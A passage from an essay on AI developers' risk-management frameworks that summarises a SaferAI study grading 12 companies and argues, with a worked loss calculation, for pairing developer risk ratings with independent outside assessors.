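A duty to follow a framework does little good if the framework is weak. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they gave each company a score, quotations from its framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

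Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best company's practice on each criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Best practice combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
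| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, which companies could improve without new science. More than half of the companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. On risk analysis, by contrast, even the best practices scored only 39%. A company could appoint an independent auditor next month, but it might not know how to measure whether a model helps people make weapons.

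Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most also reserved discretion over important decisions, with phrases such as "may consider". Such wording makes it hard for a court to find that a company broke a duty to follow its framework. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks serve better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account.

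The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careless company could score better than a careful one with a vague document. The researchers acknowledge that they graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved judgement. They took their criteria from a risk management model proposed in an earlier paper, whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. Someone who gave more weight to testing and less to corporate structure might rank the companies differently.

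A score of 34% also does not mean that a company manages a third of the risk or gets a third of its ratings right. The study did not test any ratings. It is also quickly going out of date. Two months after the study, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and Google DeepMind revised its framework in April.

### Should developers keep the power to rate?

Developers know the most about their models. They can run a model without safeguards, compare it with earlier versions and read its unedited reasoning. They also employ many of the few people who can test for advanced hacking or biological skills. In aviation, manufacturers' own employees have largely approved aircraft designs for decades, and airlines have flown those aircraft safely. On AI, BSA argues that companies' own impact assessments and risk programmes are proven tools, while outside audits are immature.

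Outsiders can get access, though, if a developer grants it or a law compels it. METR saw internal data at Anthropic, and the Commission can demand access to a model. Expertise is harder to get than access. The FAA had legal authority over the 737 MAX but knew too little about MCAS to challenge Boeing's rating. A regulator that hired one official at a time would also know too little about a frontier model to challenge its developer's rating.

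Speed is another reason to let developers rate their own models. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical, while METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. Making every model wait that long would delay defensive uses as well as dangerous ones, and some companies might do more of their work on models they never released. An outside body could instead check the tests and thresholds in advance and spend its time on the models closest to a boundary. It could also require the safeguards for the higher risk level until it finished, so that a slow review would not leave the public exposed.

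Developers have good reasons not to publish all the evidence behind a risk rating. A full account of how a model could help someone make a weapon might itself help them do it, and details of training could help a competitor. These are weaker reasons to withhold the evidence from a small number of vetted assessors, since banks and defence contractors already show inspectors confidential material. But if both the evidence and the assessors' conclusions stay secret, the public has to trust the assessors instead of the company.

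The main argument for moving the decision outside the company is that, as in the invented example, a company that bears only part of the harm will demand more evidence of danger than the public would, however good its scientists are. Outside assessors could also apply one standard to every company, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI now set different thresholds for accelerated research.

Nobody has to choose between the two entirely. A developer could propose a level and an outside assessor could have the power to raise it. Suppose that one model in ten belongs in the higher level, and that the developer under-rates 30% of those and over-rates 10% of the rest. With the losses from the invented example, 980 units for an under-rating and 20 for an over-rating, the average loss per model is

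0.1 × 0.3 × 980 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 31 units.

Now add an assessor who is no more accurate than the developer but makes independent mistakes. If either can put the model in the higher level, both have to miss the danger for an under-rating to occur. Under-ratings fall to 9% and over-ratings rise to 19%, and the average loss is

0.1 × 0.09 × 980 + 0.9 × 0.19 × 20 = 12 units.

So an assessor can be useful without being better than the developer, because the gain comes from the two making mistakes independently. An assessor who only reads the developer's test results will repeat many of the developer's mistakes. If the two always made the same mistakes, the loss would stay at 31 units, and the wrong ratings would also have an outsider's approval.
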